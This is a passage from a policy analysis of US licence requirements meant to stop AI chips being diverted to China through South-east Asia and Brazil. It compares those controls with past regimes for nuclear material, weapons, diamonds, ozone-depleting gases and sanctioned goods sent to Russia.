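Bosch reported itself, and BIS fined it half of the goods' value. If a diversion earned a 50 percent profit, a fine that size only takes back the profit. It still gives companies a reason to confess, because paying half the value for sure is cheaper than a 30 percent chance of paying twice the value. A violator with strong political protection who puts that chance at 10 percent will keep quiet.

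### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, American law has required a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement applies to every non-American recipient, even one with no Chinese customers, whereas the separate control on remote use depends on who rents the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the requirement by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

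The evidence supports naming Malaysia and watching South-east Asia generally. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing to be in the region by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for giving no reason and suggests that the most likely one is the data centre being built for TikTok at the port of Pecém. If so, the concern is who will use the chips in Brazil rather than smuggling, and the worldwide control on remote use already covers such use. C4ADS traced restricted chips to China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, but of these only Malaysia is on the list.

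BIS decides applications case by case. According to National Law Review, it considers the effect on American national security, how well the host state's export controls work, and how much that state coordinates with BIS on enforcement. An honest hospital in São Paulo could therefore lose its servers because of how Brazilian customs behaves.

Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. This exemption is sensible because American courts can reach the parent company and a patron in Jakarta can't protect it. But it also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors that have done nothing wrong.

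Being based in the United States does not guarantee that a company follows the rules either. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that CBS News and C4ADS found at least two of Nvidia's major US-based partners belong to Chinese companies. One of them, RiCloud AI, agreed to lease 300 servers to what CBS described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. The older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies helps only if the supplier finds out who owns them.

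The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments. It says Commerce will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the American export-control system. People and companies involved could be put on the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

The threat would be more effective if there were a clear test for whether a country tolerates evasion. For example, BIS could say that a country does so if it leaves a formal request unanswered for 60 days, the period BIS already uses for blocked end-use checks. A minister could then tell a friend's company that he has no choice but to answer the request.

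### Nvidia's pause and the host governments' reactions

The rule began to affect supply before any host-state official had to act on it. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-east Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro passed this on to their customers. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carried the story, nobody knew how long the pause would last, and a cloud executive complained that "no one knows how to apply for this licence". Bankers stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company planning to rent computing power to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner.

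Diario TI's *NVIDIA suspende envíos de servidores a cuatro países del sudeste asiático* cites a Wall Street Journal report that shipments should resume once Nvidia has tightened its vetting of partners in the region. As of early December, Nvidia had not announced a resumption.

Some suppliers went further than the law required. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that distributors of Nvidia chips told customers they would not sell to anyone who rents any computing power to Chinese businesses. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI abandoned a $150 million deal to lease data-centre capacity in Indonesia.

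The host governments have mostly been accommodating. On 18 November Malaysia's trade minister, Johari, said data centres should comply with the American rules and promised to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington had clarified the rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls, but Johari can avoid contradicting that policy by presenting compliance as a condition of staying in business rather than a duty under Malaysian law.

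Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her government would scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them. She also warned that new projects might never be finished without American approval, The Thaiger reports. Thailand has about 30 data centres under construction. OBON, which Bloomberg identified as the unnamed buyer in the Supermicro case and which has links to Thailand's national AI initiative, would be a good test of her promise.

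Singapore asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses and seems to be making progress. Teo met the head of BIS on 17 November. The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* reports that by 1 December Prime Minister Lawrence Wong had offered to facilitate American checks on companies in Singapore, and that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said he wanted the city to set the standard for trusted data centres. The US praised Singapore's cooperation two weeks after putting it on a list of risky countries.

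Brazil's government had made no statement by 17 November, according to The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026).

### Whether to penalise a whole country

A political patron normally risks little by protecting a smuggler, because the harm falls on another country. A licence requirement also harms some banks, landlords and builders in the patron's own country, who may have better access to the cabinet than any American diplomat. Within two weeks of the rule's release, Singapore had offered to help with checks and Thailand had promised to scrutinise importers. BIS did not have to prove a case against anyone to get either response.

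But honest companies may not do much to challenge violators who have political protection. A company that confronts a powerful family takes all the risk, while every company in the country shares the benefit. Most would rather hire a lawyer and apply for their own licence. BIS could take advantage of this preference by quickly granting licences to companies that accept surprise audits, even where it distrusts their government. The government would still have a reason to improve, because its other companies would still be waiting for licences.

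Licence criteria could even strengthen informal political networks. If a ministry's cooperation helps applicants, its officials can choose whose servers to vouch for. A well-connected cloud company would get a letter of support to BIS within days, while its competitor would have to wait or pay. BIS can reduce this risk by taking information from the ministry without letting it recommend particular buyers.

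Smugglers can also move to countries that are not on the list, and legitimate investors may follow if approval takes months. The administration can add those countries too, but each addition covers more companies that have done nothing wrong.

Chinese chips are the other alternative. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would run a national AI system on Huawei processors, though her office soon withdrew the remarks. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expects the loss of rented Nvidia servers to push Chinese developers such as DeepSeek towards Huawei faster, Diario TI reports. That would give Huawei revenue and experience, but it could also leave the company with fewer chips to sell to Malaysia, at least for a while.

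The United States could gain a lot. The Institute for Progress estimates that overseas rental provided 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22 percent. Restricting both, even imperfectly, would hurt Chinese developers in the short run. Reuters reported that one of them, Zhipu AI, had not released a model planned for November and that the restrictions could delay it into 2027. The long-run effect depends on how quickly Huawei can improve its chips and make more of them.

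A country-wide licence requirement seems justified where diversion is large and the government has refused to investigate named suspects. Malaysia comes fairly close to that description. Singapore does not, even though many of the companies involved are registered there, because it raided suspects and charged people without waiting for an American request.

### How believable the threats are

Companies evidently take the licence requirement seriously, since Nvidia stopped shipments before it knew what the rule required. Governments have more reason to doubt that Washington will carry out its threats against them.

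The Commerce Department added no one to the Entity List for 13 months, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. Reuters reported that during that time Commerce held off on listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks, because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, said after the Megaspeed listing that Commerce still needed to explain the delay. A political patron in Kuala Lumpur could conclude that a listing depends on the state of trade negotiations and try to get his friends' cases included in the talks.

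Washington also approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). That number is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, although some approved chips may be weaker than an H100 and some may never have shipped. The approvals included thousands of chips for Alibaba, whose subsidiary Apex is now on the Entity List with Megaspeed.

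Alibaba and ByteDance also suggested changes to the licence conditions. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, relayed the Chinese companies' views in a call with American agencies, according to a House committee's summary of his testimony on 2 December. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of the changes. The department says it has long discussed proposed conditions with applicants and that the final ones protected national security.

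The American government can reasonably answer the charge of hypocrisy by saying that a licence lets it choose the buyer, the chip and the conditions, and that smuggling takes that choice away. But a Malaysian minister will find it hard to use that argument to explain to voters why a local company can't get chips that Alibaba can.

The American government is also divided. WilmerHale read the rule's outside authorship as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it. BIS still has to process the licences and recommend penalties. July's easing of controls on the UAE suggests that a country's strategic value can outweigh its record of stopping diversion.

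Treating small cases consistently would probably make enforcement more credible than threatening tariffs would. If BIS always listed a company within, say, 90 days of an unexplained failure to present its chips for inspection, the company's political patron would have little to bargain over. Someone could still make an exception, but they would have to do it openly.

### When any effect could be measured

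The rule had been in force for barely two weeks by early December 2026, too short a time to judge its effect on diversion. Evidence should arrive in this order:

- 19 December 2026: the allowance for shipments already on their way ends, so most later deliveries to non-American buyers in the five countries should have a licence.
- 4 January 2027: suppliers' first reports covering a full month are due for exempt American companies.
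- 17 February: data centres with large Chinese customers must have their licences. BIS will then know how many applied, which it could compare with the number of such data centres it expected.
- About May: customs figures for the first quarter should be available from most of the countries involved.
- Spring 2028: an estimate of smuggling for the whole of 2027 might appear, if Epoch AI takes as long as it did with its figures for 2025.

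The early trade figures will be easy to misread. Nvidia's pause cuts the number of servers reaching Malaysia, so fewer can leave, whether or not customs has improved. Comparing listed countries with their neighbours can also mislead. Suppose smugglers send 1,000 chips a month through Malaysia and 1,000 through Vietnam, then move 400 from the Malaysian route to the Vietnamese one. Malaysia now handles 800 fewer than Vietnam, which looks like a success for the rule, but China still receives 2,000. Analysts need to add up the arrivals in China from every route.

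Black-market prices react faster. If the price of a smuggled server in Shenzhen rises while the official price stays the same, supply has probably tightened. A higher price also makes the next shipment more profitable, so penalties that once deterred smugglers may be too weak within months.

Prosecutions will take longest. In the Supermicro case, the broker will be sentenced about two years after the last shipments. At that pace, someone who diverts chips in early 2027 would be sentenced in about 2029. An earlier sign of enforcement would be a host state charging a company whose owner has friends in the cabinet.

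## What controls on other goods can and cannot teach

People who design rules for AI chips often borrow from the controls that governments have used for decades on other goods that smugglers want. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) uses the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as models for a system that could halt the training of dangerous AI models.

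Experience with controls on another good applies to AI chips only if the chips and their host states share the feature that made those controls work or fail. Radiation detectors at ports can catch smuggled uranium, for example, but chips give off no radiation, so the detectors' record can't show whether ports would catch smuggled chips. Lessons about bribery do apply, because a customs officer who takes bribes can let through either uranium or chips.

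### The case for the nuclear comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest comparison between AI chips and uranium. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a powder called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into material for reactors or bombs. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that may be harmless or dangerous. Both processes are slow, expensive and hard to hide completely, so inspectors could keep accounts of who holds the uranium or the chips.

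The record of nuclear controls is good enough to make them worth copying. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975, but today nine do. Sastry and colleagues add that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years. Inspections are also extensive, with the IAEA carrying out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024.

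Chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. According to Sastry and colleagues, each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. Chips are also easier to count, because they are separate items with serial numbers. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent cannot be sure whether 80 kilograms are missing, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb.

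### What the nuclear inspectors missed

Inspections don't fully explain this record, since American security guarantees also gave several countries less reason to build a bomb. Inspectors have also missed a good deal. Until 1991 they mostly checked material that governments had declared and did not routinely look for undeclared material elsewhere. Iraq hid part of a weapons programme in buildings it didn't show them at Tuwaitha, a site they visited regularly.

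Routine inspection did not uncover the nuclear weapons programmes of Iraq, South Africa or Libya. Mayhew (2023) explains that inspections under a Security Council resolution of April 1991 exposed Iraq's programme. Iraq had just lost a war and was in no position to refuse them. Kelley (2023), who took part in inspections in all three countries, writes that South Africa declared in 1993 that it had built seven nuclear devices and had already dismantled them in secret. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after American and British intelligence had found its suppliers.

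The IAEA has since gained wider powers in more than 140 countries, including access to undeclared places. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths that can pick up particles of enriched uranium years after the material is gone. A hall that held 5,000 smuggled chips last year would have no such residue, though the electricity company's records might show the power they used.

Sastry and colleagues point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. The best nuclear precedent is therefore the trade in centrifuge parts, where controls have a worse record than those on uranium. In October 2003 officials stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made them for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sent them through Dubai. The largest shareholder in the factory's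 parent company was the son of Abdullah Badawi, who became Malaysia's prime minister that month. Malaysian police concluded that the company hadn't known what the parts were for, and nobody has shown that the son or his father knew. Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law at the time. In 2010 it passed the Strategic Trade Act, which it now applies to AI chips.

The comparison also fails for models that have already been trained. A country with a stolen bomb design still needs uranium, as Sastry and colleagues note, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training that required most of the chips.

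### A deadline for noticing missing chips

Chip inspectors could directly copy one IAEA practice, deciding how large a loss they must detect and how quickly. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) gives a target of one month for detecting the diversion of one "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, about enough for a bomb.

For chips, the target could depend on how long a stolen cluster needs to train a model. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's notification threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in

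$$\frac{10^{25}}{989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 10{,}000} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about 29 days. BIS could therefore aim to notice the loss of 10,000 H100s within a month. It reports how many end-use checks it completes, but that doesn't tell Congress how long a loss of this size would go unnoticed. Missing the deadline would still be better than never finding the chips, because they do more damage the longer someone uses them.

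Inspectors can have a target and still lack access, however. After the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA reminded Iran of the one-month goal while still offering to discuss how inspectors could get into the damaged facilities.

### Weapons and the people who sign for them

In an end-user certificate, a buyer, usually a government, promises that weapons are for its own use and that it won't pass them on without permission. In March 1999, 68 tonnes of Ukrainian weapons reached Burkina Faso under a certificate that named its defence ministry as the only user. UN investigators later reported that the head of the presidential guard had signed the certificate, and that within days aircraft had taken the weapons on to Liberia, which was under an arms embargo. Burkina Faso denied re-exporting them. Another UN panel heard that Togo's president had supplied certificates to Angolan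 rebels in return for a share of the weapons. Togo denied this.

An exporter can expose a forged certificate by calling the ministry named on it, but the call is useless if the person who answers is involved in the scheme. Controls on AI chips have the same weakness. The customer who received the Gigabyte rack later found in Shanghai had signed a promise not to divert it. A minister's letter vouching for that customer would have added little if the minister was the customer's friend.

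Checks after delivery can help, but they require staff. The United States requires inventories by serial number for its most sensitive weapons. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that these inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.69 billion of such weapons sent to Ukraine, or 59 percent. The auditors did not investigate whether anyone had diverted the weapons. Ukraine wanted the weapons and had good reason to cooperate, but it was at war and there were too few people to do the inventories. Chips are easier to check because, unlike missiles in a bunker, they can respond to a location check over the network once installed.

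A buyer's dependence on the supplier helps enforcement less than one might hope. The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's 79 F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, yet Iran kept some of them flying into the 2020s with smuggled and home-made parts. Smuggled chips are easier to keep running. At the replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year recorded at the American supercomputing centre, an operator without spares would lose less than 2 percent of its chips in four years, and by then it would probably want newer ones anyway. Withholding software updates could hurt the operator sooner, especially on new models, but the old software would keep running.

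### Rough diamonds

The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, is meant to keep rebel groups from paying for wars with diamonds. Its members attach a government certificate to each shipment of rough stones and trade only with one another. In one of its better results, the scheme removed the Republic of Congo in 2004 because the country was exporting far more diamonds than its mines could plausibly produce.

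The Kimberley Process did worse in Zimbabwe. In 2008 the army seized the Marange diamond fields, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers had killed more than 200 people. Kimberley reviewers recommended suspending Zimbabwe in 2009, but the members negotiated a work plan instead and approved exports from the main mines in 2011. The scheme's definition of conflict diamonds covers stones that fund rebels, not a government's own army, and its decisions need consensus. The state mining company owned half of several ventures at Marange, so the government that certified the stones also profited from selling them. Partnership Africa Canada, a campaign group, estimated in 2012 that at least $2 billion of Marange diamonds had been stolen.

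Suspension did not stop the trade elsewhere either. After the scheme suspended the Central African Republic in May 2013, UN experts estimated that smugglers took 140,000 carats of diamonds, worth $24 million, out of the country in about a year and a half. That many diamonds weigh 28 kilograms and would fit in a suitcase. They were worth nearly 300 times as much per gram as an AI server that costs $400,000 and weighs 130 kilograms. Customs officers who inspect shipments have a much better chance of finding servers than diamonds.

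Rough diamonds also have no serial numbers, so a dealer can mix smuggled stones into a certified parcel. A chip certificate could list every serial number, and the supplier could notice if two certificates listed the same chip. Avellar and Grunewald consider a version of this in which auditors trace a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs, much as certification schemes trace sustainable commodities. They rate its effectiveness low because companies can forge the documents.

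The Malaysian and American governments both have a financial stake in the chip trade they police, and serial numbers don't remove that conflict of interest.

### Gases that damage the ozone layer

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which is probably the best record of any control discussed here. There was still a black market. Rich countries stopped making most CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and foam, by 1996, but poorer countries could go on making them until 2010. Smugglers bought CFCs where they were legal and sold them where they weren't. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated that smugglers were still moving 7,000 to 14,000 tonnes a year in the mid-2000s.

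Substitutes eventually ruined the CFC smugglers' business. Chemical companies developed other gases, and an international fund paid factories in poorer countries to switch to them. Once new refrigerators no longer used CFCs, fewer people needed smuggled ones.

The Montreal Protocol succeeds when factories replace their CFCs. Substitutes would reduce chip smuggling too, but Washington doesn't want them, because its controls lose much of their value if Huawei can replace Nvidia. The protocol's fund is easier to copy. Host states bear part of the cost of American chip controls, and Washington could pay for customs staff or equipment in return for inspection results. Paying for new laws instead would only encourage states to pass laws they don't enforce.

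Scientists could also detect violations of the protocol by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling steadily, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The next year, measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that eastern China accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the increase. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. This monitoring worked even where local officials ignored a factory, because its gas drifted abroad. Chips emit nothing that another country can measure in this way. The closest equivalent is timing a chip's replies to a server abroad, which works only while the chip is connected and its owner lets it reply.

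### Electronics sent to Russia after 2022

The re-export of Western goods to Russia is the closest comparison because it involves some of the same products, similar trading companies, and neighbouring governments that have not joined the sanctions.

The European Union banned many exports to Russia soon after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross from them into Russia with few checks. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares trade before and after the sanctions, trade in sanctioned goods and in other goods, and trade with these three countries and with the rest of the world. Combining the three comparisons removes changes unrelated to the sanctions, such as a general boom in Kazakhstan.

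They found that new routes opened within two to four months. EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. Much of this trade never reached the countries named on the paperwork. Goods sent by lorry from Germany to Bishkek, for example, would pass through Russia and apparently be unloaded there. Before the war, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded receiving between 89 and 110 percent of the vehicle parts that European countries recorded sending. In 2022 the figure was 30 percent. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that 50 to 60 percent of the suspicious trade with the three countries disappeared in this way.

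Other neighbours of the customs union had much smaller losses. Their gap between recorded exports and imports widened by about 6 percent, roughly a tenth of the change in the three member countries. Chupilkin and colleagues suggest this is because customs officers record goods leaving the union at its outer border. That is encouraging for states with weak institutions, because a customs service doesn't need to be especially good to record goods in a database.

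Malaysia has no customs union with China, and a server doesn't pass through China on its way from Taiwan to Johor. But a shipment addressed to Malaysia can still never get there. Comparing Taiwan's exports of AI servers to Malaysia with Malaysia's imports of them from Taiwan would help find such cases, while comparing Malaysian and Chinese records applies to shipments from Malaysia to China.

### Why Russia could manage without most of the re-exports

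Overall, re-exports through the three countries replaced less than 10 percent of the fall in direct exports of sanctioned goods to Russia. But for more than 450 products, the extra trade through them equalled over half of the lost direct trade. For portable computers, which share a customs heading with AI servers, it exceeded the whole loss.

After the EU embargoed exports to Russia, Russia mostly found other suppliers. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates that the embargo cut EU exports of the goods most useful for weapons by 93 percent. Countries friendly to Russia replaced half of the total loss of EU sanctioned goods in 2022 and almost all of it in 2023. Ito finds only limited evidence that these were re-exported European goods. China, Turkey and others were selling similar products of their own.

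Russia paid more for the replacements. Lefebvre (2026) finds in *The Cost of EU Export Bans to Russia and Their Circumvention* that the prices Russia paid for imports rose by more than 20 percent in 2023, and by about 40 percent for 50 strategic products. Transport and insurance added only about 3 percent. The remaining suppliers raised their prices, largely because they had less competition. Ito's figures are in dollars, so if Russia replaced the full dollar value of its lost imports at prices 20 percent higher, it would get about a sixth fewer goods.

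Lefebvre argues that circumvention is how sanctions put pressure on Russia, because it makes trade slower and more expensive. This is a fair argument, and it partly applies to chips. The average price of goods that the three countries sold on to Russia rose by about 70 percent, though partly because the mix of goods changed. Epoch AI estimates a similar markup for smuggled chips, 50 to 100 percent above the manufacturer's price. But higher prices matter less to a buyer such as Alibaba, which has plenty of money and fewer alternatives.

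China also can't replace Nvidia as easily as Russia replaced German machinery. No neutral country makes equivalent chips in large numbers, so China has to rely more on smuggling. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Leakage that was tolerable for sanctions on Russia could therefore defeat much of the purpose of the chip controls, and stopping it would achieve more than it would have in Russia's case.

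### What slowed the re-exports

The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023. Losses of these goods in transit then fell relative to those of other goods, but did not stop. The ban covered a specific route, which European exporters and customs officers could check before the lorry left.

Banks also seem to have helped. Some kinds of goods are usually sold with a letter of credit, in which a bank promises to pay the seller once the paperwork is in order. The banks on both sides have to check the customers, and regulators have fined banks heavily for breaking sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues found a substantially smaller increase in suspicious trade for these goods. This evidence is indirect, because the goods may differ from others in other ways, but it suggests that lenders could help. A large AI data centre usually needs a loan, and a bank in Singapore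 or London doesn't answer to a minister in the host state. But a smuggler whose rich customer pays in advance could do without the bank.

Persuading governments has taken far longer than opening the routes did. In 2022 the extra trade from selected advanced economies equaled 8 to 11 percent of GDP in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. That is the value of the goods, not the profit, but even a small margin would have mattered to economies of that size. A researcher quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia masters illegal trade schemes, Kyrgyzstan's dealings are booming* counts Kyrgyzstan's government and banks among the winners.

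The EU's sanctions envoy, David O'Sullivan, told Kyrgyz officials that ending the re-export of machine tools and radio equipment wouldn't cost their country anything, since nobody there made or used them, according to 24.KG's *EU Sanctions Envoy in Bishkek*. This may be true of the country as a whole, but it is unlikely to persuade the people who profit from the trade. These people can have close personal ties. The Insider's *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan* reports that the founders of a Kyrgyz importer and its Russian partner, both under American sanctions, had competed on the same fishing team, a connection that a seller wouldn't find in the company register.

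In June 2023 the EU created a power to ban exports of particular goods to a country that lets them through to Russia. It first used the power in late April 2026, against Kyrgyzstan, as Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion* reports. By then the routes through Kyrgyzstan were about four years old. A draft described in RFE/RL's *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* put EU exports of the listed machine tools and radio equipment to Kyrgyzstan nearly 800 percent above their pre-invasion level, and Kyrgyz exports of them to Russia about 1,200 percent higher. All 27 EU members had to agree to the ban, and RFE/RL's diplomatic sources thought Germany might object to protect its manufacturers.

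O'Sullivan praised Kazakhstan for taking significant measures against the transit of military goods. Yet a report described in bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* found that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025. In July 2026 the EU acted against two more Kazakh companies, three Kyrgyz companies and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov, 2026, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*). American pressure had meanwhile weakened. According to the think tank CEPA, the Trump administration kept the earlier sanctions on Russia but has added little to them. A Kyrgyz trader might reasonably have concluded that the United States, one of the two main enforcers, was losing interest.

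### Features that chips share, and features they don't

| Good | Can outsiders detect it? | Unique identity | Number of makers | Depends on its supplier | Lawful demand | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Only while connected and answering | Yes, including a secret key | Very few designers | Partly, for software and parts | Vast | A few years |
| Nuclear material | Yes, by radiation and traces | On containers and fuel, not the material itself | Few | Little | Limited, mainly reactors | Very long |
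| Weapons | Rarely | Often a serial number | Many | Advanced weapons do | Large, mainly governments | Decades |
| Rough diamonds | No | No | Many mines | No | Large | Indefinitely |
| Ozone-depleting gases | Yes, once they escape | No | Few | No | Small and shrinking | Years in a sealed cylinder |
| Electronics sent to Russia | No | Sometimes | Many | Usually little | Vast | Years |

The larger the lawful market for a good, the less an inspector can infer from finding it. Highly enriched uranium in an airport warehouse is an emergency, but a pallet of AI servers there is probably on its way to a legitimate customer, so the inspector needs to know who the customer is.

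Because chips age, inspectors have an easier task than nuclear accountants. BIS could stop tracking a chip after six or seven years, but plutonium must be accounted for however old it is. Delay also does more harm with chips, because a case that takes three years to reach court may concern chips that have already done most of their useful work.

Having only a few chip designers is an advantage, but it fades once the chips reach small resellers, and it may be temporary. Ansari warns that controls built into the hardware could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and by then other companies may be making competitive chips.

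Unlike the other goods, AI chips can be used remotely. A rifle or a diamond has to reach its buyer, but someone in Shanghai can use chips that are in Johor. For rented chips, the rules that make banks identify their account holders are a better model than any control on goods.

### Governments that don't control what they sign for

The nuclear, weapons, diamond and ozone systems all start with a statement from a government. Under nuclear safeguards, each country accounts for its own nuclear material and reports it, and international inspectors check the reports. This assumes that the government knows what its facilities hold and can make them comply. Iraq's government met both conditions, so it could hide a weapons programme and, after losing a war, could be forced to let inspectors in.

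Scher and Thiergart state similar assumptions in their proposals for verifying AI agreements. They assume strong political will, governments that play a major part in AI development, and well-resourced states as the main cheats. These assumptions are reasonable for a treaty between the United States and China. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume the political will exists yet, but governments would still have to carry out many of their measures, such as licences and a chip registry.

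A host state with a strong informal network can break the rules without its government having decided to. The trade minister may report that no chips are missing because nobody has told him who imported them, or because his cousin owns the data centre and he is protecting him. Inspectors following the nuclear model treat the first report as an error and the second as a lie by the state, but they take both back to the same ministry for correction. That could fix an honest error, but if the minister is protecting his cousin, it would alert the cousin that inspectors had found a problem.

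The choice of punishment has the same problem. Sanctions on a country make more sense when its ruler ordered the violation, as in Iraq, than when a reseller and two officials are responsible. The Russian case suggests starting with the exporters, carriers and banks, most of which are outside the network's reach.

A more modest IAEA practice, saying where it cannot reach a conclusion, would suit such countries. The IAEA long excused states with very little nuclear material from most inspections. Some still use the original version of that arrangement, which limits what inspectors can do there, and the IAEA now says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion about them. BIS could likewise publish a list of countries where it has verified the AI chips, where it has found some missing, and where it doesn't know.
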